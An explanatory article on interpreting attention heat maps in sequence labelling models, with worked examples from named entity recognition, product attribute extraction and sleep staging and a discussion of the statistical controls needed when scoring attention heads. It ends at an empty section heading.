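# Attention maps as evidence that a sequence labelling model uses context

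## Sequence labelling, attention weights and what it means to use context

Sequence labelling is the task of giving a label to every item in a sequence, such as a part of speech to each word of a sentence or a sleep stage to each half-minute of a recording. A model that does this is called a sequence labelling model, or tagger. Many taggers for text are transformers, neural networks in which the internal vector for each word takes in information from the other words, in proportions set by numbers called attention weights. These weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map, and researchers often present such maps as evidence that a tagger uses the surrounding words to choose a label. Judging that evidence requires knowing what the weights are and what exactly it means to say that a model "uses context".

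### The task and its labels

The two most common sequence labelling tasks are part-of-speech tagging, which is older, and named entity recognition (NER). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, illustrate part-of-speech tagging with "book", a verb in "book that flight" and a noun in "hand me that book". NER means finding the names in a text and giving each a type. Its standard English benchmark is CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters news stories described in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder). The benchmark has four types: person (PER), location (LOC), organisation (ORG) and miscellaneous (MISC). In the paper's sample sentence, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", a tagger should label "U.N." as ORG, "Ekeus" as PER and "Baghdad" as LOC. A name counts as correct only if both its type and its exact boundaries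 are right. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (how many of the names the tagger found are correct) with recall (how many of the names in the text it found).

Names can run over several words, while a tagger labels one item at a time. Ramshaw and Marcus, in *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning*, got round the same problem for noun phrases by moving the brackets into the labels. In the version now standard, B marks the first word of a name, I marks each later word of it and O marks everything outside, with the type attached to B and I. "Jane Villanueva of United Airlines Holding" then becomes B-PER, I-PER, O, B-ORG, I-ORG, I-ORG. Four types give nine labels. (Ramshaw and Marcus used B only where one phrase directly followed another, and the original CoNLL-2003 files do the same.)

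### Two designs of tagger

Huang, Xu and Yu (2015), in *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging*, were the first to apply to the standard benchmarks a design that dominated for some years. An LSTM is a recurrent network: it moves through the sentence a word at a time and carries a memory along. One LSTM runs left to right and another right to left, and the tagger joins their states at each word to compute a score for every possible label there. Picking the best label at each word separately can produce nonsense, such as I-PER straight after B-LOC. A conditional random field (CRF) on top prevents most of this by scoring neighbouring labels together. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, score a whole sequence of labels for a sentence of $n$ words by adding up two kinds of terms:

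$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} P(t, y_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{n} A(y_t, y_{t+1})$$

Here $P(t, y_t)$ is the network's score for label $y_t$ at word $t$, and $A$ is a learned table of scores for moving from one label to the next. The labels $y_0$ and $y_{n+1}$ mark the start and end of the sentence. The tagger outputs the label sequence with the highest total score, so each word's predicted label depends partly on the labels around it.

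The other design is a fine-tuned transformer encoder. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a transformer to fill in randomly hidden words from the words on both sides. For NER, they added a label classifier, without a CRF, on top of the final vectors and trained the whole network on labelled sentences. BERT's tokens are words or pieces of words, and the classifier labels each word from the final vector of its first token. The 12-layer model scored 92.4 F1 on CoNLL-2003 and the 24-layer model 92.8.

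Encoders suit sequence labelling because each token can draw on the words on both sides of it. In most large language models, a token can draw only on what comes before it, which is a handicap when the deciding word comes later. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) addresses this by feeding the sentence in twice, so that each token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy. Large models have caught up with encoders on clean text. In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026), a Qwen3 model with about 4 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.753 on CoNLL data, against 0.739 for the encoder GLiNER-large. On noisy text with unfamiliar names, the encoder led by 0.599 to 0.506. The study still recommends encoders for use on devices when speed and reliability are also considered.

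### Where an attention weight comes from

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and defined its attention step as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. These vectors are the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. Softmax turns a row of these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The output for the token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight.

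We can compute the row for "Jordan" in the three tokens "flight to Jordan", using made-up vectors. The query for "Jordan" is (1, 1, 1, 1), so $d$ is 4 and we divide the scores by $\sqrt{d} = 2$.

| Token read | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flight | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (2, 0) |
| to | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
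| Jordan | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |

The output for "Jordan" is 0.67 × (2, 0) + 0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.24 × (0, 2), or about (1.42, 0.58). The weights 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 form one row of the attention map, and "flight" and "to" have their own rows. Each row sums to one in any sentence, so a weight is a share. The weight of 0.67 on "flight" means that "flight" scored higher than the other two tokens, but it doesn't measure how much the sum affects anything the model computes later.

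An attention head is one such computation, with its own learned matrices for making queries, keys and values. A layer runs several heads in parallel and joins their outputs, and a transformer stacks many layers. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single sentence yields 144 attention maps, which are awkward to reduce to one answer. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, tried to reduce BERT's attention weights to one number for the word and one for its context, taking the maximum or the mean across heads. The two numbers were about the same with either method.

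The network adds the heads' output to the token's existing vector. If $x$ is the vector that enters the attention step, the vector that leaves it is $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$, where the sublayer is the attention step and LayerNorm rescales the result. Adding the unchanged $x$ in this way is called a residual connection. It means that a head at "Jordan" could put all its weight on "flight" and the vector at "Jordan" would still contain what the network already had about that token. A second sublayer, the feed-forward network, then transforms each position separately and has its own residual connection. In an encoder, attention is therefore the only step that passes information between positions. From the second layer on, the vectors it passes are already mixtures of several positions, so information from "flight" can also reach "Jordan" through "to".

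### "Jordan" in two sentences

Agarwal and colleagues list contexts that determine the type of any name placed in them. For example, X has to be a location in "The flight to X leaves in two hours" and a person in "My name is X". "Jordan" fits both, since it is a country and a common given name. The target token is the item whose label one wants to explain, here "Jordan". Its context is everything else in the input (for a name of several words, everything outside the name). Context words that should determine the label are cues, such as "flight to" in the first sentence and "name is" in the second.

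"Jordan" is the fourth word in both sentences, so a BERT tagger starts from the same vector for the word and its position. If it then labels "Jordan" LOC in one sentence and PER in the other, the difference can only have come from the other words.

Now suppose someone shows a heat map for the flight sentence with a bright cell where the row for "Jordan" meets the column for "flight", and writes that the tagger uses context. That could mean any of four things, and each asks for more than the one before:

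1. A head puts weight on the cue. Somewhere in the network the row for "Jordan" has a large number under "flight".
2. Information from the cue enters the target token's vector. This is context mixing.
3. The label depends on the context. A relevant change in the other words would change the label, or at least its probability. This is context use in the proper sense.
4. The label depends on the right cue, and not on an accident of the data that happens to give the same answer.

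The map establishes that a head puts weight on the cue, and nothing further. A weight multiplies a value vector, and if the value vector for "flight" is close to zero, very little arrives at "Jordan" however bright the cell. Mixing, in turn, can happen without any effect on the label. The final vector may contain a trace of "flight" that the classifier's weights all but cancel, or the evidence from the name itself may be so strong that the trace makes no difference. (The order is not strictly a ladder, either. In a tagger with a CRF, context can also act through the labels of neighbouring words, without ever entering the target's own vector.)

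The two "Jordan" sentences can show that a tagger uses context, by the argument about identical starting vectors, but not that it uses the right cue, because they differ in much more than the cue. In "My name is Jordan" the name ends the sentence, and a tagger that had learned to call any ambiguous name at the end of a sentence a person would get both right. Real corpora contain similar regularities. Agarwal and colleagues found that 32% of the organisation names in the CoNLL-2003 test data occur in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", where the digits after a name are a good sign that it stands for a team. In their Wikipedia data the share is zero. A tagger that relies on those digits is using context, but in a way that would not help it on ordinary prose.

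### Correct labels without any context

A tagger can label many names correctly without using context, so a correct label for one of these names is not evidence that it did. "Baghdad" is a location in nearly any news story, and a tagger that has memorised this will label the word correctly even if the rest of the sentence is deleted.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well a system can label words from the word alone and from the context alone. Their lookup system gives each word its most frequent label in the training data. Their word-only BERT receives one word at a time, in both training and testing. For the context-only score, they used the ordinary fine-tuned BERT and replaced the word being tested with a placeholder. All scores are per-token F1. The systems in the CoNLL and Wikipedia columns were trained on CoNLL-2003, and those in the last column were trained on MUC-6, an older news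 corpus.

| System | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Word-only BERT | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| Context-only BERT | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| Full BERT | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

On CoNLL-2003, a model that cannot use context scores 80.3, partly because about 65% of the name tokens in the test set also occur in the training set. The word alone is much less useful on the Wikipedia text, where the overlap is about 42%. The context-only row is a rougher estimate. The placeholder did not appear in fine-tuning, which probably lowers the score, but hiding one word at a time leaves the rest of a longer name visible, which raises it.

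Part-of-speech tagging needs even less context. Jurafsky and Martin report that giving each English word its most frequent tag is right about 92% of the time, compared with about 97% for people and the best systems. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) froze RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and replaced every attention map with one in which each token attends only to itself, so that no information could pass between positions. They then trained a small classifier on the resulting vectors. Part-of-speech F1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.87, while NER F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.55. Some of the NER loss may have little to do with context as defined here, because the change also stops information from passing between the pieces of a single rare name.

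A tagger could label "Baghdad" as LOC from the name alone. A heat map shown beside that correct label is therefore almost no evidence that the tagger used context, even if the weights fall on "heads for". The informative cases are ambiguous names like "Jordan" and names that were not in the training data.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An attention map that highlights "flight" looks right because a person would have picked the same word. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They consider plausible but unfaithful explanations dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with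 a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

An attention map is always an accurate record of what one head computed. When someone offers it as the reason for a label, it becomes an explanation and needs checking like any other. The idea that attention has built-in interpretability is about as old as the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any method's built-in interpretability is only a claim until someone has tested it.

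Jacovi and Goldberg advise against the most natural test, which is to ask people whether the maps make sense. People who could recognise a faithful map by eye would already understand the model and would not need the map. Correct labels can't be used to judge a map either, because an explanation has to be faithful even when the model is wrong. If a tagger labels "Jordan" an organisation in the flight sentence, a faithful map highlights whatever caused that error, however odd it looks. Nor are maps shown to be faithful when they help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do well because they would learn to distrust the maps that highlight punctuation, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model produced its output.

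The remaining option is to treat the map as a prediction about the model and try to refute it, for instance by erasing the words it marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Even this test assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. The assumption can fail in a sentence like "The flight to Jordan leaves in two hours", where a tagger might be able to label "Jordan" correctly from either "flight" or "leaves in two hours". Erasing one of them would then change nothing, even though the tagger relies on both.

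Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be faithful for every model and input, and prefer to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input. There is still no settled way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that keeps their distinction, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. For a tagger, a graded answer might well be that its attention maps are a fair guide for ambiguous names but a poor one for names it has memorised.

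## How attention heat maps are produced and read in sequence labelling

A published figure usually shows a single attention map, although BERT computes 144 for every sentence. To make that map, a researcher has to choose a layer, pick a head or combine several, merge word pieces into words, and decide which cells to draw. Each of these choices can change which word looks brightest.

### Choosing a layer and combining heads

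The simplest map shows the attention weights of a single head. Heads vary widely, and some follow fixed patterns that have little to do with meaning. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT in *What Does BERT Look At?* On average, four heads put more than half their weight on the previous token, and five others put more than half on the next one. BERT has 144 heads, so someone who wants a bright cell between "Jordan" and "flight" will probably find one. A single-head map is therefore weak evidence unless its author chose the head before looking at the sentence, or at least explains the choice.

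Averaging the weights over heads avoids having to choose a head, but the average can hide a pattern found in some heads or show one that no head has. The table gives made-up weights for the "Jordan" row in "flight to Jordan".

| | flight | to | Jordan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average of A and B | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Head C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
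| Head D | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Average of C and D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Head A puts clearly more weight on "flight" than on the other words, but averaging it with head B gives an almost even row. Neither head C nor head D puts its largest weight on "flight", yet "flight" is the brightest word in their average. Other ways of combining heads give different results. *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces* (Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues, 2021) describes AttViz, a visualisation tool that offers the maximum, minimum, standard deviation and entropy as well as the mean. Taking the maximum of C and D gives 0.40 for "flight" and 0.55 for each of the other two words, so "flight" drops from first place to last.

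A plain average also weights every head equally, whereas the network combines the heads' outputs with a learned matrix that can amplify one head and nearly cancel another.

Choosing which layer's attention to plot involves a trade-off. In the first layer, each position still represents its own word, but eleven more layers separate those weights from the label. The last layer feeds the classifier directly, but by then each position's vector mixes in information from other words, so a weight on the position of "flight" is not simply a weight on that word.

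### Word pieces and special tokens

BERT splits rarer words into pieces (about 8% of the words in Clark and colleagues' data), and names are often rare. To get weights between whole words, Clark and colleagues add up the weights that a word's pieces receive and average the weights that the pieces give. Suppose BERT splits "Ekeus" into "Eke" and "us". If "heads" gives 0.2 to "Eke" and 0.3 to "us", it gives 0.5 to "Ekeus". If "Eke" gives 0.6 to "official" and "us" gives 0.2 to it, then "Ekeus" gives 0.4 to "official". Each word's row of weights still sums to one.

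Averaging the rows of a split word has a drawback for a tagger. BERT's classifier reads only the first piece of a word, so in the last layer the row for "us" doesn't affect any label. The relevant weight there is the first piece's weight of 0.6, which the average of 0.4 understates. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) represents a whole word by the vector of its first piece, which is closer to how such a tagger works.

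BERT also adds special tokens to its input, including a separator at the end of each text. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Separator columns make a figure hard to read, so Clark and colleagues left them out of one of theirs. Leaving them out is harmless as long as nobody rescales the remaining weights. If a row puts 0.80 on the separator and 0.06 on "flight", deleting the separator and rescaling the row to sum to one raises the weight on "flight" to 0.30.

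### Rows, columns and the diagonal

A row of the map shows where one position takes information from, and a column shows which positions take information from it. Within a layer, only the weights in the row for "Jordan" directly affect the vector at "Jordan". Rows and columns are easy to confuse. For example, Clark and colleagues found a head in layer 9 in which prepositions attend to their objects. In "flight to Jordan", that head would produce a bright cell in the row for "to" and the column for "Jordan". Information would move from "Jordan" into "to", so the cell would not show that "to" helped to label "Jordan".

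Some figures colour the sentence itself instead of drawing a table, which leaves room for only one number per word. That number can be the column average, which is the mean weight a word receives from all the rows. A column average can't show what any one label depends on. Suppose the row for "Jordan" puts 0.90 on "flight" and the row for "flight" puts 0.05 on itself. If the two rows were exchanged, each column would still contain the same numbers and have the same average, but "Jordan" would put only 0.05 on "flight".

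AttViz displays the diagonal of the map, the weight that each word puts on itself. Škrlj and colleagues consider this most useful for classifying whole texts, where single words often determine the class. For a tagger, the diagonal cell is the only one in each row that does not show attention to context.

### OpenTag and the words "with" and "and"

Zheng, Mukherjee and colleagues (2018) designed the tagger OpenTag to extract attributes such as flavour, brand and scent from Amazon product listings. They presented its heat map as an explanation of its labels. From "duck, fillet mignon and ranch raised lamb flavor", the tagger should extract three flavours. It uses the B, I and O labels, plus E for the last word of a value.

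A bidirectional LSTM first computes a state $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer then compares every pair of words $t$ and $t'$:

$$g_{t,t'} = \tanh(W_g h_t + W_{g'} h_{t'} + b_g)$$

$$\alpha_{t,t'} = \sigma(W_a g_{t,t'} + b_a)$$

$$l_t = \sum_{t'=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,t'} h_{t'}$$

The matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ are learned. The new vectors $l_t$ go to a CRF.

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores, so the weights in a row need not sum to one. They could all be 0.9 or all be 0.01. A bright cell in OpenTag's map therefore means only that the cell's own score was high, not that one word outscored the others, as it would in a softmax map.

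These equations also contain no residual connection. The CRF receives $l_t$ in place of $h_t$, so a word's own state gets through only in proportion to the weight the word puts on itself. (The other states contain traces of the word too, because the LSTM has already passed information along the title.)

Zheng and colleagues print the attention map for one dog-food title, with lighter cells for larger weights. Four white cells near the centre lie where the rows for "beef" and "liver" meet the columns for "with" and "and". They conclude that "with" and "and" are important for deciding the labels of "beef" and "liver", and they find this sensible because "with" and "and" join neighbouring flavours. They say the example shows that the model "has learned the semantics of conjunctions".

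There is good evidence that the attention layer itself helps. When extracting flavours from dog-food titles, OpenTag scored 86.3 F1, compared with 84.4 for the same LSTM and CRF without attention and 84.5 for the LSTM alone. It beat the version without attention in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.3 F1 points. Zheng and colleagues also collected the 200 words that received the most weight from words inside flavours, and another 200 that received the most from words outside them. In a two-dimensional plot of the LSTM's states, "with", "and" and "&" were close together. After the attention step, words with the same label formed clearer groups.

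None of this validates their reading of the map. An F1 gain measures the effect of the whole layer over hundreds of titles, while the reading concerns two words in one title. The layer could raise F1 by spreading general information about the product across the title, or just by adding parameters, even if "with" and "and" were irrelevant to the label of "beef". Zheng and colleagues did not delete "with", or set its weight to zero, to see whether "beef" and "liver" kept their labels.

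Another of their results is more informative about context. OpenTag still scored 82.4 when no flavour in the test titles had occurred in training, so it can't have relied on memorised whole flavours. But single words such as "chicken" may have recurred in new combinations, and OpenTag starts from pretrained word vectors, which place an unseen flavour close to known ones. Either would let it recognise a new flavour without using much of the rest of the title.

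### SleepTransformer and the "influence" of neighbouring epochs

Clinicians score sleep by dividing a night's recording into 30-second epochs and labelling each one as wake, REM sleep or stage N1, N2 or N3. The target is the epoch being labelled, and the context is the other epochs. *SleepTransformer* (Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tagger that labels 21 consecutive epochs at once from the brain's electrical activity (EEG). One stack of transformer layers turns each epoch into a vector, and a second stack passes information between epochs. On recordings from a study of 5,791 people, the tagger reached 87.7% accuracy, about the same as the best earlier systems.

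Phan and colleagues proposed two visualisations to overcome clinicians' distrust of black boxes. The first is a heat map over the EEG signal, which they produce by summing the attention matrices across heads and then summing each column. The second, which they call "epoch influence", is a bar chart of the target epoch's row of attention weights from the last layer of the second stack. They argue that it closely resembles manual scoring, because a clinician who finds little evidence in an epoch looks at its neighbours.

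Phan and colleagues show attention heat maps for two sequences of 11 epochs from the same person. In one, the sleeper goes from N2 to wake and then to N1. The rows for N2 epochs have their tall bars over the N2 epochs on the left, and the rows for wake epochs have theirs in the middle. The bars in the N1 rows are spread out. Phan and colleagues attribute this to N1's resemblance to both wake and N2, and infer that the model uses the context to help recognise N1. In the other sequence, the tall bars for N2 and N3 lie far from the change of stage, where the signal is probably more typical. The model labels one epoch N3 where the human scorer chose N1, and they suggest that the human label may be wrong.

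These readings are plausible, but it is hard to think of a chart that would have counted against them. Concentrated bars count as a sign that the model has found the relevant epochs, and scattered bars as a sign that it is drawing on the context.

Inferring "influence" from an attention weight, and then relating that influence to clinical practice, takes several steps. The table lists them for one example, a tall bar over epoch 2 in the chart for epoch 9.

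| Claim | What it still needs |
| --- | --- |
| In the last layer, epoch 9 puts a large weight on position 2 | Nothing, since the chart shows it |
| Much of the final vector at epoch 9 comes from epoch 2 | The size of the value vector at position 2, the size of what the residual connection carries, and what earlier layers had already mixed into both positions |
| The stage given to epoch 9 depends on epoch 2 | A second run with epoch 2 changed or removed |
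| The model scores sleep as a clinician does | Clinicians' own account of which epochs they relied on in the same recording |

Phan and colleagues supply only the top row. They base their comparison with clinicians on a published scoring manual and don't report asking clinicians which epochs they had used. They acknowledge that summing heads may lose the structure of individual heads, and that their charts are not necessarily the best way to interpret the model. Later work can be less careful. *Transformer-Based Sleep Stage Classification Enhanced by Clinical Information* (2025) credits SleepTransformer with "interpretable attention maps" without further comment.

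There is also a duller explanation of how attention helps in sleep staging. Stages usually last for many epochs, so blending each epoch with its neighbours removes a lot of isolated errors. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Random Transformers as Adaptive Sequence Smoothers for Sleep Staging*, placed a transformer with random, untrained weights on top of a fixed model that describes single epochs. Accuracy on one dataset rose from 68.0% to 72.9%, and training the transformer took it to 77.3%. They derive an approximation for what random attention does on average:

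$$\mathbb{E}[K] \approx C_0 \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + C_1 X X^\top$$

Each row of $X$ is the vector of one epoch, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $K$ contains the dot products between the attention outputs for every pair of epochs. The $C_0$ term is the same for all pairs and represents general blending. The $C_1$ term is larger for epochs that are alike, and Liu and colleagues argue that it keeps different stages distinct.

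Their formula describes the layer's outputs, not its attention weights, so it doesn't prove that an untrained SleepTransformer would produce the same bar charts. Drawing them would be an easy check. Smoothing also explains only part of the gain in accuracy. On recordings from the same large study that Phan and colleagues used, the untrained transformer accounted for only 2.8 of the 9.4 points gained by the trained one. But the experiment shows that an attention layer can raise accuracy before it has learned anything about which epochs matter, which is a further reason not to treat a better score as support for a map. A tagger that merely smooths still uses context, since different neighbours would change some of its labels, but it doesn't weigh evidence in the way that Phan and colleagues describe.

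### More recent sleep-staging models

In *Towards Interpretable Sleep Stage Classification Using Cross-Modal Transformers*, Pradeepkumar, Anandakumar and colleagues (2022) draw similar bar charts for a model that takes eye movements as well as EEG as input. They calculate the bars by computing new dot products between the vectors that summarise the epochs and applying a softmax, so the bars are not the weights that the model used. Two N2 epochs will tend to have similar summary vectors because both have to lead to the label N2. They can therefore get tall bars for each other even if the model used no information from one to label the other.

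The same study contains much better evidence that context matters. A version of the model given one epoch at a time reached 80.8% accuracy, and a version given 15 reached 84.3%. The difference was largest for stages that are hard to recognise in isolation: F1 rose from 45.3 to 54.3 for N1 and from 77.4 to 86.7 for REM. A bar chart beside an easy epoch is therefore weak evidence that the model uses context, just like the heat map beside "Baghdad".

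With newer models, one has to check what the tokens are. The transformer in *SleepEffFormer* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) takes 94 tokens, each covering about 0.6 seconds of signal, all from a single 30-second epoch. The network receives no other epochs, so its attention map can't show any use of neighbouring epochs, which is the context that matters for sequence labelling. Neighbouring epochs come in only afterwards, when a majority vote over five consecutive predicted labels replaces the middle one. The vote raises the F1 averaged over stages from 77.1 to 78.9.

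To make a map, Paul and colleagues average the last layer's attention weights over its four heads and then over all 94 rows. This is the column average again, but it is reasonable here because the model gives the whole epoch one label, based on the mean of the 94 final vectors. In the mean of a head's outputs over all positions, each value vector counts in proportion to its column average. The same calculation would be wrong for a tagger that labels each of the 94 slices separately. Paul and colleagues report that their maps reveal physiologically sensible features, but they print none of them. Their four figures show the architecture, the scores for each stage, a confusion matrix and the training curves.

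In *Sleep Stage Classification across Heterogeneous EEG/EOG Channels with Multi-Channel Differential Transformer*, Chin, Yew and colleagues (2025) go further in testing the maps of their model, SleepDIFFormer. The model computes two softmax maps and subtracts a multiple of one from the other, so the resulting weights can be negative and don't sum to one. The researchers draw these weights over the signal layer by layer, then mask the features with the largest weights. On one dataset, masking the top five cut accuracy from 78.4% to 44.6%, while masking five at random left it at 78.9%. This is evidence that the model relies on the slices its maps highlight. However, those slices also lie within one epoch. A separate attention layer passes information between 20 epochs, and neither the maps nor the masking covers it.

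### What attention maps are good for

Attention maps can rule out some uses of context. Programmers hide positions from a model by setting their attention weights to exactly zero, so that nothing can pass directly from those positions through that head. A map can show mistakes in this masking, such as weight on the padding that fills short sentences up to a fixed length. In a tagger built on a left-to-right language model, all cells to the right of the diagonal should be zero. If they are, "leaves in two hours" cannot affect the label of "Jordan" in a single pass, even if a person would use those words to choose the label.

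Maps are also good for finding fixed patterns, provided that one looks at many inputs. For example, Clark and colleagues found heads that attend to the previous or next token. Averaging over sentences is appropriate here because the conclusion is about how a head generally behaves, not why the model assigned any one label.

Odd attention patterns can point to problems in the training data. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) describes a classifier that attends heavily to place names or neutral words, and suggests using such patterns to guide data cleaning. A name tagger that attends to digits after organisation names could have a similar problem, since many organisations in CoNLL-2003 come from sports results. Counting those cases in the training data would be more useful than drawing more maps. Tools for this kind of debugging are less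 common for taggers than for text classifiers. Younes (2025), in *DeformAr*, notes the general lack of interpretability work on NER and presents a debugging framework for Arabic and English name taggers that combines attention analysis with measures of the data, the model's confidence and its errors.

Finally, a map can suggest a testable hypothesis. If OpenTag relies on "with" to label "beef", swapping "with" for a neutral word should change that label or at least lower its probability. If SleepTransformer relies on the epochs with the tallest bars, removing them should affect the predicted stage more than removing other epochs of the same stage.

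## Scoring attention maps against annotated words, with controls

A heat map of one or two sentences can suggest a hypothesis, and the next step is to check it on hundreds. If annotators have marked the cue in each sentence, a program can compute the percentage of sentences in which a head's largest weight falls on the cue. That percentage needs a baseline, because a head can match many cues by chance or because cues tend to appear in the same position.

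### Counting matches

Clark and colleagues scored BERT's heads this way for grammatical relations in newspaper text. They treated each of the 144 heads as a classifier that pairs every word with the other word that has the largest weight. In "book that flight", a head that tracks direct objects should pick "book" in the row for "flight". To score the "Jordan" hypothesis, one would do the same with names and the words that determine their type.

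Related words often stand at a fixed distance from each other, so a head that always attends one place to the right can score well without tracking grammar. Clark and colleagues therefore added a fixed-offset baseline, which always guesses the word at whatever distance works best for the relation. For direct objects, the best head was right 86.8% of the time and the baseline 40.0%. For noun compounds, the figures were 70.4% and 70.2%, so that head's score is not evidence that it tracks anything beyond position. The highest score, 99.1% for verb particles such as "up" in "give up", is less striking because the baseline scored 91.4%.

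Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the larger BERT, which has 384 heads. They added a second comparison, an untrained BERT with random weights. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses by the best head for each relation.

| Relation | Trained BERT | Fixed offset | Untrained BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
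| Direct object | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adverbial modifier | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Adjectival modifier | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |

The untrained model is easier to beat than the fixed offset. For adjectives, the trained model beats the untrained one by 73 points but the fixed offset by only 5, so reporting only the first comparison would make the result look far stronger than it is. The offset comparison matters particularly for name taggers, since cues like "flight to" usually come right before the name. Another way to control for position is to filter the sentences, as *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) does by leaving out those in which the linked words are less than two tokens apart.

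Counting only the largest weight ignores its size. In a row of ten words, a weight of 0.11 can win. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, use a ratio instead:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{average weight on the expected words}}{\text{average weight on all words}}$$

A head that spreads its weight evenly has a ratio of 1. If there are ten words and one cue, a weight of 0.3 on the cue gives a ratio of 3. Pande and colleagues found that a few extreme sentences can inflate a head's average ratio, so they credit a head with a role only if a significance test puts its mean above a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and a head has a ratio of 1 in 90 sentences and 25 in the other 10. Its mean is 3.4, but the ratios vary so much that the head fails the test (p is about 0.29). With 1,000 sentences in the same proportions it would pass, even though it gives the cue only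 an even share of its weight in nine sentences out of ten. The share of sentences that match is therefore worth reporting alongside the mean.

### The best of 144 heads

All these scores belong to the best head that the researchers could find, and searching for the best head produces good scores by itself. Suppose that every head puts its largest weight on a random word, and that every sentence has ten words, one of them the cue. Each head then has a 10% chance of a match. Over ten sentences, the chance that a particular head gets at least four matches is only 0.0128. The chance that at least one of 144 heads does so is

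$$1 - (1 - 0.0128)^{144} \approx 0.84$$

So a researcher who searches all the heads will probably find one that matches the cue at least 40% of the time, four times the chance rate, when there is nothing to find. Using more sentences shrinks the effect:

| Sentences searched | Median score of the best head | Expected score of that head on new sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 30% | 10% |
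| 100 | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 12.5% | 10% |

(The calculation assumes that the heads are independent. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer tend to behave alike, which makes the real number of tries smaller than 144.)

The remedy, also shown in the last column, is to choose the head on one set of sentences and report its score on another. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models gather evidence, never uses the same trial to select a head and to evaluate it. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) averages the ten best heads because noise in a small validation set probably affects the choice of a single best head.

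A stricter significance level also helps. At the usual 5% level, up to about seven of 144 random heads will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of heads, so a head in the ten-sentence example needs six matches to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish because it lacked such a correction. The paper reproduces the problem with an untrained BERT, where parts of the internal vectors for 300 film-review sentences correlate with sentiment at the 5% level. A correction should remove these findings. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network, and those require the untrained model as a control.

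Testing on held-out sentences can rule out luck, but it can't show that a score measures what its name suggests. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) audited a method that ranks heads by their supposed contribution to socially biased answers, using the heads' outputs rather than their attention weights. The rankings were stable, with a correlation of about 0.95 between two halves of the data, but the choice of prompt alone explained 64% of the variation in the score. Within a single prompt, the biased answers were almost exactly the ones that named a social group, so the data could not separate bias from the mention of a group. Similarly, a head that always attends two words to the left would match "flight" in "flight to Jordan", and its score would be just as stable on similar phrases in new sentences.

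### Negation scope

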